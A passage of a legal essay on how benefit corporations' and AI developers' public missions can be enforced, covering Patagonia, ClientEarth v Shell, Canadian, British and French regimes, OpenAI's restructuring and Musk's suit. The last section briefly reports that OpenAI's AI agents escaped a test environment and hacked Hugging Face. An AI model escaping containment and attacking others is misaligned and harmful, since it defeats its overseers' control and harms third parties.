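Vague purposes also make a suit harder to win. Patagonia's charter, for example, promises a supportive working environment, but it only requires the company to "endeavor" to be inclusive and to provide health care, child care and paid time off for volunteering. Joo points out that the charter doesn't mention wages, job security or working conditions. Patagonia turned down its remote customer service workers' requests for raises and later told them to move or resign. Neither decision clearly broke a promise in the charter.

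Patagonia's pledge to give one percent of its revenue to environmental groups is much easier to check. But Patagonia adopted it in 1985, long before benefit corporations existed, and only the company's board and its two owners could sue over it. Since 2022, one owner, a nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective, has held 98 percent of the equity as nonvoting shares. The founding family's trust holds the other 2 percent, which carries all the votes.

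The Collective receives the profits that Patagonia doesn't reinvest, and spends them mostly on protecting the environment. If a court made Patagonia spend more on its call-centre staff, most of the money would come out of the Collective's budget. So even a shareholder with good motives may have a reason not to sue on the workers' behalf.

### Owners who chose the form

In many benefit corporations, the owners also run the business. Manesh, whom Chang quotes, thought it "absurd" to expect them to sue themselves. This is probably enough to explain why suits against small companies are rare.

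Larger companies have outside investors, but many of those investors mainly want a return. Dorff and his co-authors identified 295 Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) that raised money from early-stage investors between 2013 and 2019. These companies had raised over $2.5 billion, some of it from ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms. Dorff and his co-authors suspected that the companies' legal form was a secondary factor in those firms' decisions to invest.

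Some investors do care about a company's mission. Brett McDonnell's *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, a 2025 essay on Dorff's book, distinguishes investors who would give up some profit for the mission from those who back it because they expect it to be profitable. Those who expect a profit would not want a suit that cost the company money. Those willing to give up profit might, but McDonnell thinks such a suit would probably fail. The lack of enforcement also makes it harder for a sincere founder to attract investors who care about the mission for its own sake, because they have little reason to trust a promise that nobody can enforce.

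### Missing reports

A shareholder who doesn't help run the company needs a way to find out what it has done, and the benefit report is meant to provide one. In July 2014 Murray looked for reports from the 123 benefit corporations formed in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia by the end of 2012. He expected 30 to 60 percent of the companies to comply. He searched their websites and, if a company had none, tried to contact its managers or registered agent. He did this within a week because he worried that word would spread and companies would rush to write reports.

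Twenty-three of the companies were no longer active. Of the other 100, only eight had a report. Another 24 had no website; 22 of those never replied, and the other two said they hadn't written a report.

These were mostly small, new companies, and some may not have known the rules. One company's representative told Murray that it had no report because it had no revenue yet, but the law makes no such exception. Murray thought compliance was already rising by the time he published, partly because he had been talking about his results. Even so, Dorff wrote in 2025 that most companies were still not complying and most states were not enforcing the reporting requirement. Some of the existing reports can't be much use to a shareholder, such as one that named "John Franco" as the third-party standard the company had used to assess itself.

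None of the four states in Murray's study expressly penalized companies for failing to report. Minnesota did, by revoking the company's status as a public benefit corporation. This is a poor deterrent for a company that would rather not have a balancing duty, because losing the status frees its directors from that duty.

Missing reports alone probably do little to explain why suits are so rare. Owners who run a company already know what it has done, and outside shareholders can ask to inspect its books, as the judge told MPower's investors. The reports would be more useful to journalists, customers and neighbours, who can't sue.

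### Giving up the status

A company can also stop being a benefit corporation, which in Delaware takes only an ordinary charter amendment. Jens Dammann's 2024 study, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined the nineteen benefit corporations that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies set up to buy other businesses. Only four had charters that required a supermajority (more than a simple majority of votes) to drop the status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a clause.

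If a shareholder won an order about a company's future conduct, the other shareholders might therefore vote to drop the duty. This risk makes suing less attractive, but it probably isn't a major reason suits are rare. Dammann notes that a company can abandon its social goals under pressure from investors without amending anything. As long as nobody enforces the duty, directors have little reason to ask for a vote to drop it.

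### The suits that lawyers do bring

Shareholders do sue benefit corporations when they can win money. Dorff, citing the law professor James Park, reports that about a quarter of the listed PBCs in his book had faced federal securities class actions, in which investors claim that a company misled them and that they lost money as a result. Some of the suits survived the company's first attempt to have them dismissed.

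Securities suits avoid most of the obstacles to enforcing the balancing duty. Investors sue over their own losses, so they don't need to own 2 percent of the company, and lawyers can combine thousands of small claims and be paid from the settlement. The judge decides whether a statement was misleading, which is easier than deciding whether a board weighed everybody's interests properly.

Customers can sometimes sue over false advertising for similar reasons. Suppose a coffee company falsely advertises that it pays its farmers a living wage. Under many states' consumer protection laws, buyers could recover the extra they paid, and some of those laws also make the company pay the buyers' legal fees if they win.

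But the farmers would get nothing from such a suit. Both kinds of suit also depend on what the company has said, so a company can protect itself by promising less. The suits may still discourage false promises. Park worries that listed PBCs could lie about their social achievements as well as their finances, because they face the same pressure from public investors as other companies.

### Compliance, youth or quiet settlement

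A more innocent explanation for the lack of suits over the balancing duty is that the PBC form is young. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that were publicly traded in 2026 or planned to be soon, and many haven't been public for long. But listed PBCs have been public long enough for investors to bring securities suits against about a quarter of those in Dorff's book. Youth may explain some of the shortage, but the lack of money to be won probably explains more.

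Suits may also be rare because directors are doing their duty. People who choose this form may well care more than most about their workers and neighbours, and a duty to weigh interests is easy to comply with. The missing reports are only weak evidence against this explanation, because conscientious directors of a five-person business can easily forget paperwork. Dammann also found no statistically significant difference between listed PBCs and similar ordinary companies in their scores for environmental, social and governance performance, but with only nineteen PBCs, he could easily have missed a modest difference.

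Shareholders may also be settling their complaints privately. If a board gives in when a shareholder threatens to sue, the public may never hear about it. Once she files a derivative suit, however, a judge usually has to approve any settlement, so court records would show it.

A better search could help separate these explanations. The Grunin Center is working with Andrew Verstein, a law professor whose Corporate Census covers about 100 million business formations and has a separate category for benefit corporations. Researchers could match the names of benefit corporations against court filings, including suits that ended without an opinion. They could also ask company lawyers how often shareholders threaten to sue or inspect the books, and how often boards then change their minds.

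If suits are rare because disputes are settled quietly, lawyers should report many threats and many concessions. If they are rare because the companies are young, they should become more common as the companies get older, even if the law stays the same. If they are rare because plaintiffs lack money, they should appear first where plaintiffs can recover their costs or where an advocacy group will pay them. It would be harder to show that suits are rare because directors are complying, since somebody would have to look at how directors make decisions.

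### Dorff and Joo

Dorff and Joo agree that shareholders can rarely enforce the balancing duty. Dorff still thinks the form is useful, because the statutes are "excellent reinforcement tools" for companies that already mean well. Directors who want to treat people better get clear permission to sacrifice some profit. Writing the report makes them review what they have done, and the form helps them attract employees, customers and investors who will hold them to the mission.

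Dorff also thinks a duty can influence directors even if no court will enforce it. Lawyers tell the directors of ordinary companies that they must maximise profits. Boards then tie executives' pay to the share price, and executives act accordingly. If lawyers told directors to balance interests instead, the advice might gradually change how companies behave.

Joo thinks benefit corporation statutes create a "false impression of reform". In his view, directors of ordinary companies were always free to consider workers and neighbours, so the new form gives them no new freedom. It may even do harm by suggesting that ordinary companies aren't allowed to be generous. Joo attributes companies' bad behaviour to greed, stock-based pay and investors who can replace the board, and the form removes none of these. He prefers laws that restrict harmful conduct directly.

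Some of Joo's evidence concerns B Lab's certification, which ordinary companies can also get. Nestlé's coffee business Nespresso received it in 2022, even though it had answered "None of the Above" to a question about whether it had verified certain aspects of labour and environmental performance in its supply chain. Such a certificate could easily mislead customers. But the example doesn't show that the legal form makes companies behave worse, a claim Joo argues for without data.

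Dorff's case is reasonable for companies whose owners already mean well, but it offers much less to Patagonia's call-centre staff or to the neighbours of a company whose directors have stopped caring about them. McDonnell agrees with much of Dorff's analysis but wants stronger enforcement now. Dorff fears that this would deter founders and tie up companies in meritless suits, when the aim should be to make companies "10% better". McDonnell replies that deterring founders who care mainly about profits would be a good thing. Dorff's worry is reasonable for a small start-up, but much less so for Anthropic, which can afford to defend a few suits.

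A little evidence supports Dorff's view. He cites Patrick Corrigan, who found that listed PBCs disclosed more than comparable companies about several aspects of how they manage their workers. But a company can disclose more without treating its workers any better. A more useful study would follow companies that adopt the form and compare their layoffs, injuries and pollution with those of similar companies that don't. Well-meaning founders might behave well under either form, so the most informative cases would be companies whose founders have left or that are short of money.

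## Have other countries given non-shareholders a way to enforce?

American benefit corporation statutes leave enforcement almost entirely to shareholders, who seldom gain anything by suing. Some other countries let more people start a case. A Canadian court can hear a complaint of unfair treatment from anyone it considers a "proper person". In France, an employee or a competitor can ask a court to remove a company's label as a mission-driven business. In Britain, only the company and its shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company, but there is a public regulator for companies set up to serve a community. None of these arrangements seems to have produced many cases on behalf of workers, neighbours or the public.

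### Britain's duty to have regard

Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they honestly think will best promote the company's success for its members, who are usually its shareholders. In doing so, they must consider employees' interests, relationships with suppliers and customers, and the company's effects on the community and the environment. Unlike directors with Delaware's balancing duty, British directors have to consider these interests only as part of deciding what is good for shareholders. A board that closes a factory must therefore think about the town but doesn't have to spend any money on it.

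The director owes this duty to the company. If the board won't sue, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, and Britain sets no minimum shareholding. But the shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue, and the judge must refuse if a director acting in line with the duty would not pursue the claim. Employees and neighbours without shares can't apply for that permission.

India's Companies Act 2013 has stronger wording. Section 166 requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, its shareholders, its employees and the community, and to protect the environment. But the Act's petitions and class actions are mainly for shareholders and depositors. The central government can also go to the company tribunal if it thinks a company is being run against the public interest, but employees have no equivalent right.

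### ClientEarth's 27 shares in Shell

The best-known attempt to use section 172 over climate change is *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (High Court of Justice, 2023). ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, owned 27 shares, worth a few hundred pounds, in the oil company Shell. It asked for permission to sue all eleven directors on Shell's behalf.

Shell had a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and ClientEarth argued that the directors had no credible way to reach it. Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its fuel, and Shell had no target before 2050 for cutting the total of these emissions. It was also building oil and gas projects that held an estimated 2.48 billion barrels. ClientEarth also argued that the directors were failing to comply with a Dutch court's 2021 order to cut the group's emissions by 45 percent by 2030. A Dutch appeal court overturned that order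 in 2024.

Because the directors owed their duty to Shell, ClientEarth had to argue that all this threatened Shell's shareholders, who might end up owning oil fields that nobody wanted. It could not base the claim on the losses of people whose homes might flood.

Mr Justice Trower turned ClientEarth down on the written submissions in May 2023 and again after a hearing in July. He held that section 172 depends on what directors honestly believe, so a director who makes an honest but unreasonable mistake hasn't breached it. Directors also owe a duty of reasonable care. To show a breach of that duty, ClientEarth needed evidence that no reasonable board could have acted as Shell's did, and Trower expected evidence on such a complicated question to come from experts. ClientEarth's main witness was one of its own lawyers, who said he had no expertise in climate science or in forecasting oil prices.

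Shell's climate policy also weakened ClientEarth's case. ClientEarth argued that the policy was unreasonable, and Trower thought this was inconsistent with any suggestion that the directors hadn't considered climate change. Almost any large company could make the same defence, since one that affects many people usually has a policy about them.

Trower also objected that ClientEarth had concentrated on climate risk and hadn't explained how the directors went wrong in weighing it against everything else. The Delaware judge in the MPower case made a similar criticism three years later. Both rulings make it harder to sue over one group's interests.

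ClientEarth also had trouble naming a remedy. It wanted the court to order Shell to adopt a climate risk strategy that complied with the directors' duties. Trower thought this too vague, because a court would have to keep settling arguments about whether Shell was obeying. A more precise order would have been easier to police but would have interfered more with the running of the business. He saw no use in declaring that the directors had breached their duties, and suggested that a shareholder who wanted to express that view should seek a vote at the general meeting. Shell's shareholders had already voted on its strategy, with 80 percent in favour in 2022. The shareholders who wrote to support ClientEarth's claim held about 0.17 percent of the shares.

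For affected people, the most important part of the ruling is about motive. Trower accepted that ClientEarth sincerely believed its claim would be good for Shell. But he asked whether it would have sued without its own policy agenda, and drew a "very clear inference" from its 27 shares that its real interest lay elsewhere. A shareholder who fails this test isn't acting in good faith, which counts strongly against permission. The Court of Appeal refused to hear the case in November 2023, according to *ClientEarth v Board of Directors of Shell*, an entry in Climate Change Laws of the World's database of climate cases.

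The claim belongs to Shell, and the motive test sensibly aims to stop a campaign group from taking charge of it by buying 27 shares. But the test leaves very few people to sue on anyone else's behalf. Shareholders who care only about money have little reason to bring such a case, and a judge may turn away those who care more about something else. A large pension fund that worried about both its returns and the climate might be allowed to sue, because a second motive doesn't disqualify a shareholder who would have sued for the company's sake anyway.

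### A regulator for community interest companies

Britain has taken a different approach with community interest companies, which must benefit a community and face limits on passing assets to their owners. Some run village shops or local bus services. Britain introduced this type of company in 2005 and had more than 32,500 of them by 2024, according to the *Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2023-2024* (Regulator of Community Interest Companies, 2024).

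Anyone can complain to the regulator without owning shares or hiring a lawyer. The regulator's powers are also stronger than a shareholder's under the American statutes. Under the 2004 Act that created this type of company, the regulator can investigate a company, sue in its name, remove a director in serious cases and ask a court to wind the company up.

In practice the regulator doesn't use its powers to investigate complaints, according to Preston in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, an opinion piece on a charity news site. The regulator is one official, whose main job is chief executive of the national companies register, and nine colleagues help part-time. Their budget for one year was £474,000, or less than £15 per company. The Charity Commission, which oversees charities in England and Wales, has about £220 per charity.

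The regulator received 36 new complaints in 2024-25, about one for every 900 companies. That might mean that most of these companies behave well, and many are probably too small to do much harm. But some people complain elsewhere. The Fundraising Regulator, which handles complaints about how organisations ask for donations, received 73 about community interest companies in the year to August 2025, mostly about problems such as pressure to give and misleading appeals.

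The regulator holds back partly because the Act allows it to use its powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in this type of company. But £15 a company wouldn't pay for many investigations even if the Act encouraged them.

### Canada's "proper person"

Canada's federal company statute includes an oppression remedy, which lets a court correct oppressive or unfair conduct by a company or its directors. Investors, directors and officers can apply, and so can anyone else the court considers a "proper person". The court can make any order it thinks fit, such as cancelling a transaction or making the company or its directors pay compensation. A successful applicant can therefore get money for herself, which the American benefit corporation statutes rule out.

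On its face, this would let a court hear an employee, a neighbour or an environmental group. But the statute also requires the plaintiff to show unfairness to the interests of a security holder, creditor, director or officer. Employees, customers and neighbours aren't on that list, so a court could accept one of them as a proper person and still find that she had no grounds for complaint under the statute.

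The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). BCE owned the telephone company Bell Canada, and a group of investors had agreed to buy BCE with mostly borrowed money. It would have been the largest such deal in Canadian history, according to Bradley's law review article *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders*. Bell Canada was to guarantee much of the debt. This threatened holders of Bell's debentures, a type of long-term bond, because a company with more debt is more likely to default. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the bondholders argued that Bell had led them for years to expect that their bonds would keep an investment-grade rating.

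According to York University's *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008), the court first asked whether the evidence supported the expectation the bondholders claimed, and whether that expectation was reasonable. If so, it then asked whether the company had violated the expectation in a way that was oppressive or unfair. Another Mondaq summary lists what a court may consider in answering the first question, including past practice, what the company has said and what the plaintiff could have done to protect herself.

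The bondholders lost. They could reasonably expect the directors to consider their interests, and the directors had done so. If the bondholders wanted protection against new debt, they could have bargained for it when they lent the money. The court also wrote that "directors owe their duty to the corporation, not to stakeholders". Ontario Condo Law, a blog on condominium law, quotes this line as a lesson for the people who run condominiums.

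A neighbour would have a better answer than the bondholders on one of these points, because she never had a chance to bargain with the company. She might also be able to rely on its public promises. The law firm Osler, in *Key lessons from the BCE decision*, warned companies that their statements could create reasonable expectations among particular stakeholders. An AI developer's published promises about how its models will treat third parties are statements of this kind. But a tenant whose landlord uses a model to negotiate would still have to show unfairness to someone on the statute's list. Canada's statute also doesn't govern Delaware companies such as Anthropic.

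People who have never invested in a company sometimes win. In *Downtown Eatery v. Ontario* (2001), the Ontario Court of Appeal applied a similar provincial statute to a nightclub manager who had sued for wrongful dismissal. Before his case came to trial, the owners reorganised their businesses in a way that left his employer unable to pay him. The court made two directors pay him personally.

The manager won because the company owed him money, which made him a creditor. Patagonia's remote workers would have had a much weaker case, because a board doesn't make people creditors by giving their interests too little weight. Canadian courts regularly hear oppression claims, but mostly from shareholders and creditors. No well-known decision gives the remedy to someone whose only complaint is that a company harmed her community or the environment.

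### France's mission label

Since 2019 a French company of any legal form has been able to call itself a *société à mission*, or mission-driven company. More than 1,000 had done so by 2023, according to *Le rapport de mission, journal de bord d'une transformation* (2023), a paper by the consultancy Utopies. The company must put a purpose and specific social or environmental objectives in its articles, and set up a committee, including at least one employee, to monitor them. In a company with fewer than 50 employees, one person can do the committee's job.

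An independent verifier then checks whether the company is meeting its objectives, normally at least every two years. The verifier can see any relevant document and visit the company's sites, according to the French government's guide, Service-Public's *Quality of "mission business"* (2025). The company must publish the verifier's latest opinion on its website and keep it there for at least five years. These rules are formally much stricter than those for American benefit corporations, which can usually assess themselves. However, the French company normally chooses its verifier and can keep the same one for up to twelve years.

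If something goes wrong, *Article L210-11 of the French Commercial code* (French Business Law) lets the public prosecutor or "any interested person" ask the president of the local commercial court to order the company to stop using the label. The judge can add a fine to make the company obey. The government's guide lists competitors and employees as examples of interested persons. A neighbour or an environmental group would presumably have a good argument too, at least if one of the company's objectives concerned them.

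The plaintiff must show either that the company has broken one of the formal conditions, for example by having no committee, or that the verifier has found an objective unmet. She can't ask the judge to decide for himself that the company has failed in its mission. Dubost and Lescure had earlier proposed an even narrower version of the rule in *Amendement no 2422*, which would have let people go to court only if the committee had failed to do its monitoring for two years in a row.

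Verifiers can excuse a missed objective. In the opinion published by the renewable energy company CVE (2026), which covers three objectives, the verifier recorded that the company had not attained the second but accepted that circumstances explained this, and counted the objective as respected. The method came from a guide by an association of mission-driven companies. It may well be fair, since a company can miss a target through no fault of its own, but anyone who wanted to sue CVE over the missed target would have had nothing to rely on.

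The formal conditions look like a more promising basis for a case because companies often break them. KPMG (2023) studied 50 mission-driven companies and found that 56 percent of the reports it examined didn't include the verifier's opinion. *Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, published in the newsletter machineasens, covers 537 companies that had adopted the status by May 2022, only 24 percent of which had published an opinion on their websites. Some of the others may have had innocent reasons, but an interested person could have found many companies to complain about.

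Of the available opinions, 78 percent were positive. Roughly 28 companies received opinions that were not, and at least some of those opinions probably gave grounds for removing the label. Yet no court seems to have removed it in any reported case. A few removals may have gone unnoticed, since commercial courts' urgent orders often go unreported, but a large number would have been hard to miss.

### Whether losing a label is a real penalty

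The simplest explanation for the lack of French cases is that a plaintiff would win so little. If an employee persuades the court that her company has no mission committee, the company has to remove the words "société à mission" from its website and letterhead. She gets no money, and the company doesn't have to treat her any better.

The label brings no tax or legal advantages, so losing it matters only if customers, staff or investors care about it. The publicity might worry a food company that prints the label on every packet much more than a company that makes parts for other manufacturers. Threatening the food company with a case could help the employee more than bringing one, because she could offer to drop the threat if the company set up the committee.

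Removing the label is still a better penalty than revoking a benefit corporation's status, as Minnesota does, because the French court's order affects only the company's use of the words. The objectives apparently stay in the company's articles until shareholders remove them, and the government's guide warns that a company and its directors may be liable for ignoring them. In principle, an injured person could seek damages under that ordinary liability, but she would have to prove that the breach caused her loss.

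France's experience is also some evidence that wide standing doesn't lead to a flood of nuisance suits. More than 1,000 companies were open to a challenge from any interested person, many of them seem to have broken the rules, and hardly anybody went to court. But a nuisance suit works only if the company would pay to be rid of it, and few companies would pay much to keep this label. The French figures therefore don't show what would happen if neighbours could sue for damages. Canada's experience is more useful on that question because its remedy offers real money. Canadian courts have managed the risk of nuisance suits by limiting who counts as a proper person and which expectations count as reasonable, but those limits exclude most affected people.

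Wider standing also does little unless someone has both a reason to sue and the money to do it. In April 2023 a commercial court near Paris gave a company a month to meet the requirements of a different label, for the "social and solidarity economy", or lose it. This was the first such order, although the label had existed since 2014. The case was brought by a regional chamber that represents businesses in that sector and so had an interest in keeping companies that didn't qualify from using the label. No public authority does this for mission-driven companies, and machineasens calls for the government to appoint one. The example of Britain's regulator of community interest companies suggests that such an authority would also need an adequate budget.

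## Can attorneys general or donors enforce an AI developer's public mission?

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity called the OpenAI Foundation still appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they have a power over OpenAI that they lack over most benefit corporations. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used that power to get twenty commitments from OpenAI. Elon Musk, an early donor, also tried to hold OpenAI to its original mission, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

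### Why charities need a public enforcer

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous for any one of them to speak for the rest. If a fund for educating poor children pays its chairman's rent, no particular child can show that the money would have gone to her. The law therefore has a public official, usually the state attorney general, act for all the beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

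An attorney general resembles a child's guardian more than a shareholder does, because she sues for the beneficiaries' sake. But courts can rarely make an attorney general sue, whereas they can replace a guardian who neglects a child.

In California, some people other than the attorney general can also sue to enforce a charitable trust. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, traces how this came about. Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue. Then, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority. Relying on the attorney general alone had practical problems, so the court allowed suits by anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust. It still wanted to protect charities from harassing suits by the general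 public, but it saw little risk of harassment from trustees, because a charity has few of them and they are already responsible for its affairs.

California's Corporations Code now lets a charity's directors, officers and members sue, along with people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. The attorney general can also authorise a private party, known as a relator, to sue in the public's name. The relator usually pays for the case, but the attorney general can take it over or end it. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, so a translator who has lost her clients to ChatGPT is one of its beneficiaries, but she can't sue on that basis unless the attorney general authorises her as a relator.

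### Why these powers don't reach an ordinary benefit corporation

A charity holds its assets for the public, while a benefit corporation holds them for its shareholders, even if its directors must weigh other interests. So directors who ignore the neighbours of a benefit corporation's factory haven't diverted charitable money. The names are confusing because California law calls a common type of charity a "public benefit corporation" and Delaware uses the same name for a for-profit company.

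Delaware's statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balancing duty. The attorney general can ask a court to revoke any Delaware company's charter for abusing its powers, but a court is unlikely to revoke Anthropic's because its directors gave too little weight to the interests of a group such as translators. No charity has ever controlled Anthropic, so attorneys general can't use charity law to make its directors pursue the mission in its charter. They can still sue the company under laws that apply to every company, such as those against deceptive advertising.

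OpenAI nearly put itself in the same position. Under a plan it announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would have run the business while a separate nonprofit gave money to causes such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the plan, explained in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general would have had no power over the business through charity law, and that only shareholders would have had any recourse if it had grossly disregarded the mission.

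### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The nonprofit's most valuable asset was then its control of the subsidiary. Giving up that control meant giving up charitable property, so the attorneys general had some authority over the decision.

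Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review of OpenAI's conversion in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In California, more than fifty organisations petitioned the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the conversion until he had valued the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent charities (San Francisco Foundation, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). They put the assets at up to $300 billion. A coalition's complaint argued that Bonta could act even though OpenAI was a Delaware corporation, because it had built up its assets and done most of its work in California (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*).

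The petitioners didn't get the transfer they requested, but in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed a revised restructuring in October. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

Jennings issued a statement of no objection that set out her conditions for letting the deal go ahead. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that contains nearly the same conditions. Both documents require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the balancing duty, under which directors could lawfully decide that profit outweighed a safety concern. Both also keep a safety committee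 inside the nonprofit that can halt a model's release.

### The terms of California's memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accept. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The Attorney General can therefore argue in court that OpenAI broke a specific promise, which is easier to prove than a breach of fiduciary duty. The memorandum sets no fines, so he would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to keep its promise.

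OpenAI also has to keep him informed. Senior managers of the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes: a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the rights of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count. The memorandum gives Bonta time to study the change and go to court, but it doesn't give him a veto. To stop the change, he would have to persuade a judge that it was unlawful.

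He can hire experts to review such a change, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. This covers only the four kinds of change that require notice. The memorandum provides no money for an expert to check the annual report or work out why a safety test went wrong.

Some of the promises are weaker than they look. For example, OpenAI promised that the company's charter would contain a clause telling directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The charter contains that clause, so OpenAI could argue that it has kept this promise even if the directors ignore the clause. Bonta might then have to argue that the nonprofit's directors breached their own duties by leaving the company's directors in office. The memorandum also lets the nonprofit's board give up the nonprofit's special shares, which would end its control of the company.

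### Who could sue over a broken promise

Under its terms, the memorandum applies only to its two parties, OpenAI and the attorney general. If OpenAI never published a mission report, the translator would have very little chance of making it do so. California courts sometimes let outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, but are wary of this when the government is a party. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money in return for promising jobs to disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. When the jobs didn't appear, some of those residents sued, and the state's supreme court held that they couldn't enforce the contracts. The translator, as one of eight billion beneficiaries, would probably have a weaker claim than those residents, who belonged to a definite group that was supposed to get specific jobs.

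The nonprofit has a better legal position. Its 26 percent stake is far above Delaware's 2 percent threshold, so it could sue the company's directors for breaching their duties, and the attorneys general could press it to do so. But in September 2026 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people deciding whether to sue would have been potential defendants.

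### Musk's suit as a donor

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which is a duty to use property for a particular charitable purpose. He said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He wanted a court order undoing the for-profit structure and $150 billion for a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

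Traditionally, a donor couldn't bring such a case. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars, said that the person who created a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, took a similar view when discussing OpenAI with Fortune (2025), saying that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from converting.

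California's courts have become more willing to let donors sue. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery complained that the university hadn't appointed anyone qualified to fill it. The university argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the court disagreed and let the donor go ahead. The 2012 edition of the Restatement added donors who create a trust to the list of people who may enforce it.

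In March 2025, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring because it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, Law360 reported in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that she would have been inclined to block the plan if a trust had clearly existed.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that Musk had standing. OpenAI had objected that he gave through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which are accounts at other charities, and those charities legally own the money. She answered that excluding such donors would greatly reduce enforcement for a large number of charitable trusts. She also rejected the argument that California's rules couldn't apply to a Delaware nonprofit, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California. She left it to the trial to decide whether Musk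 had attached conditions to his money, which mattered because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust.

The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, because it found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, so he missed the deadline if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent him the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and in 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he at least didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. After a three-week trial, the jurors rejected this in less than two hours, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory,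 but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and that the result would set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He will probably struggle, because the date by which he should have discovered the breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings. Goldman adds that the judge thought the evidence for the verdict substantial enough to dismiss the claims immediately.

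No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust or whether Musk's gifts created one. The ruling that he could sue helps other donors, but it comes from a single trial judge, and judges elsewhere may prefer the older rule.

A three-year time limit makes a mission hard to enforce, because companies tend to abandon missions gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in charge, but by 2024 he was too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring this kind of claim, which allows more time to see where a series of small changes is heading.

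Donors' interests can also differ from the public's. Musk owns a competing AI developer, and OpenAI's lawyer accused him of using the suit to attack a rival. Even a well-meaning donor enforces the conditions he attached to his gift, which may not be what other people need. For example, Musk wanted OpenAI's technology to be open source, but many safety researchers think that releasing the most powerful models openly would be dangerous. Donor enforcement is hardly an issue at Anthropic, because the company raised its money from investors.

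### What the attorneys general did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in early November that Delaware had also served OpenAI with a subpoena.

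Bonta sued two weeks later, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit mainly claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community at large, and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

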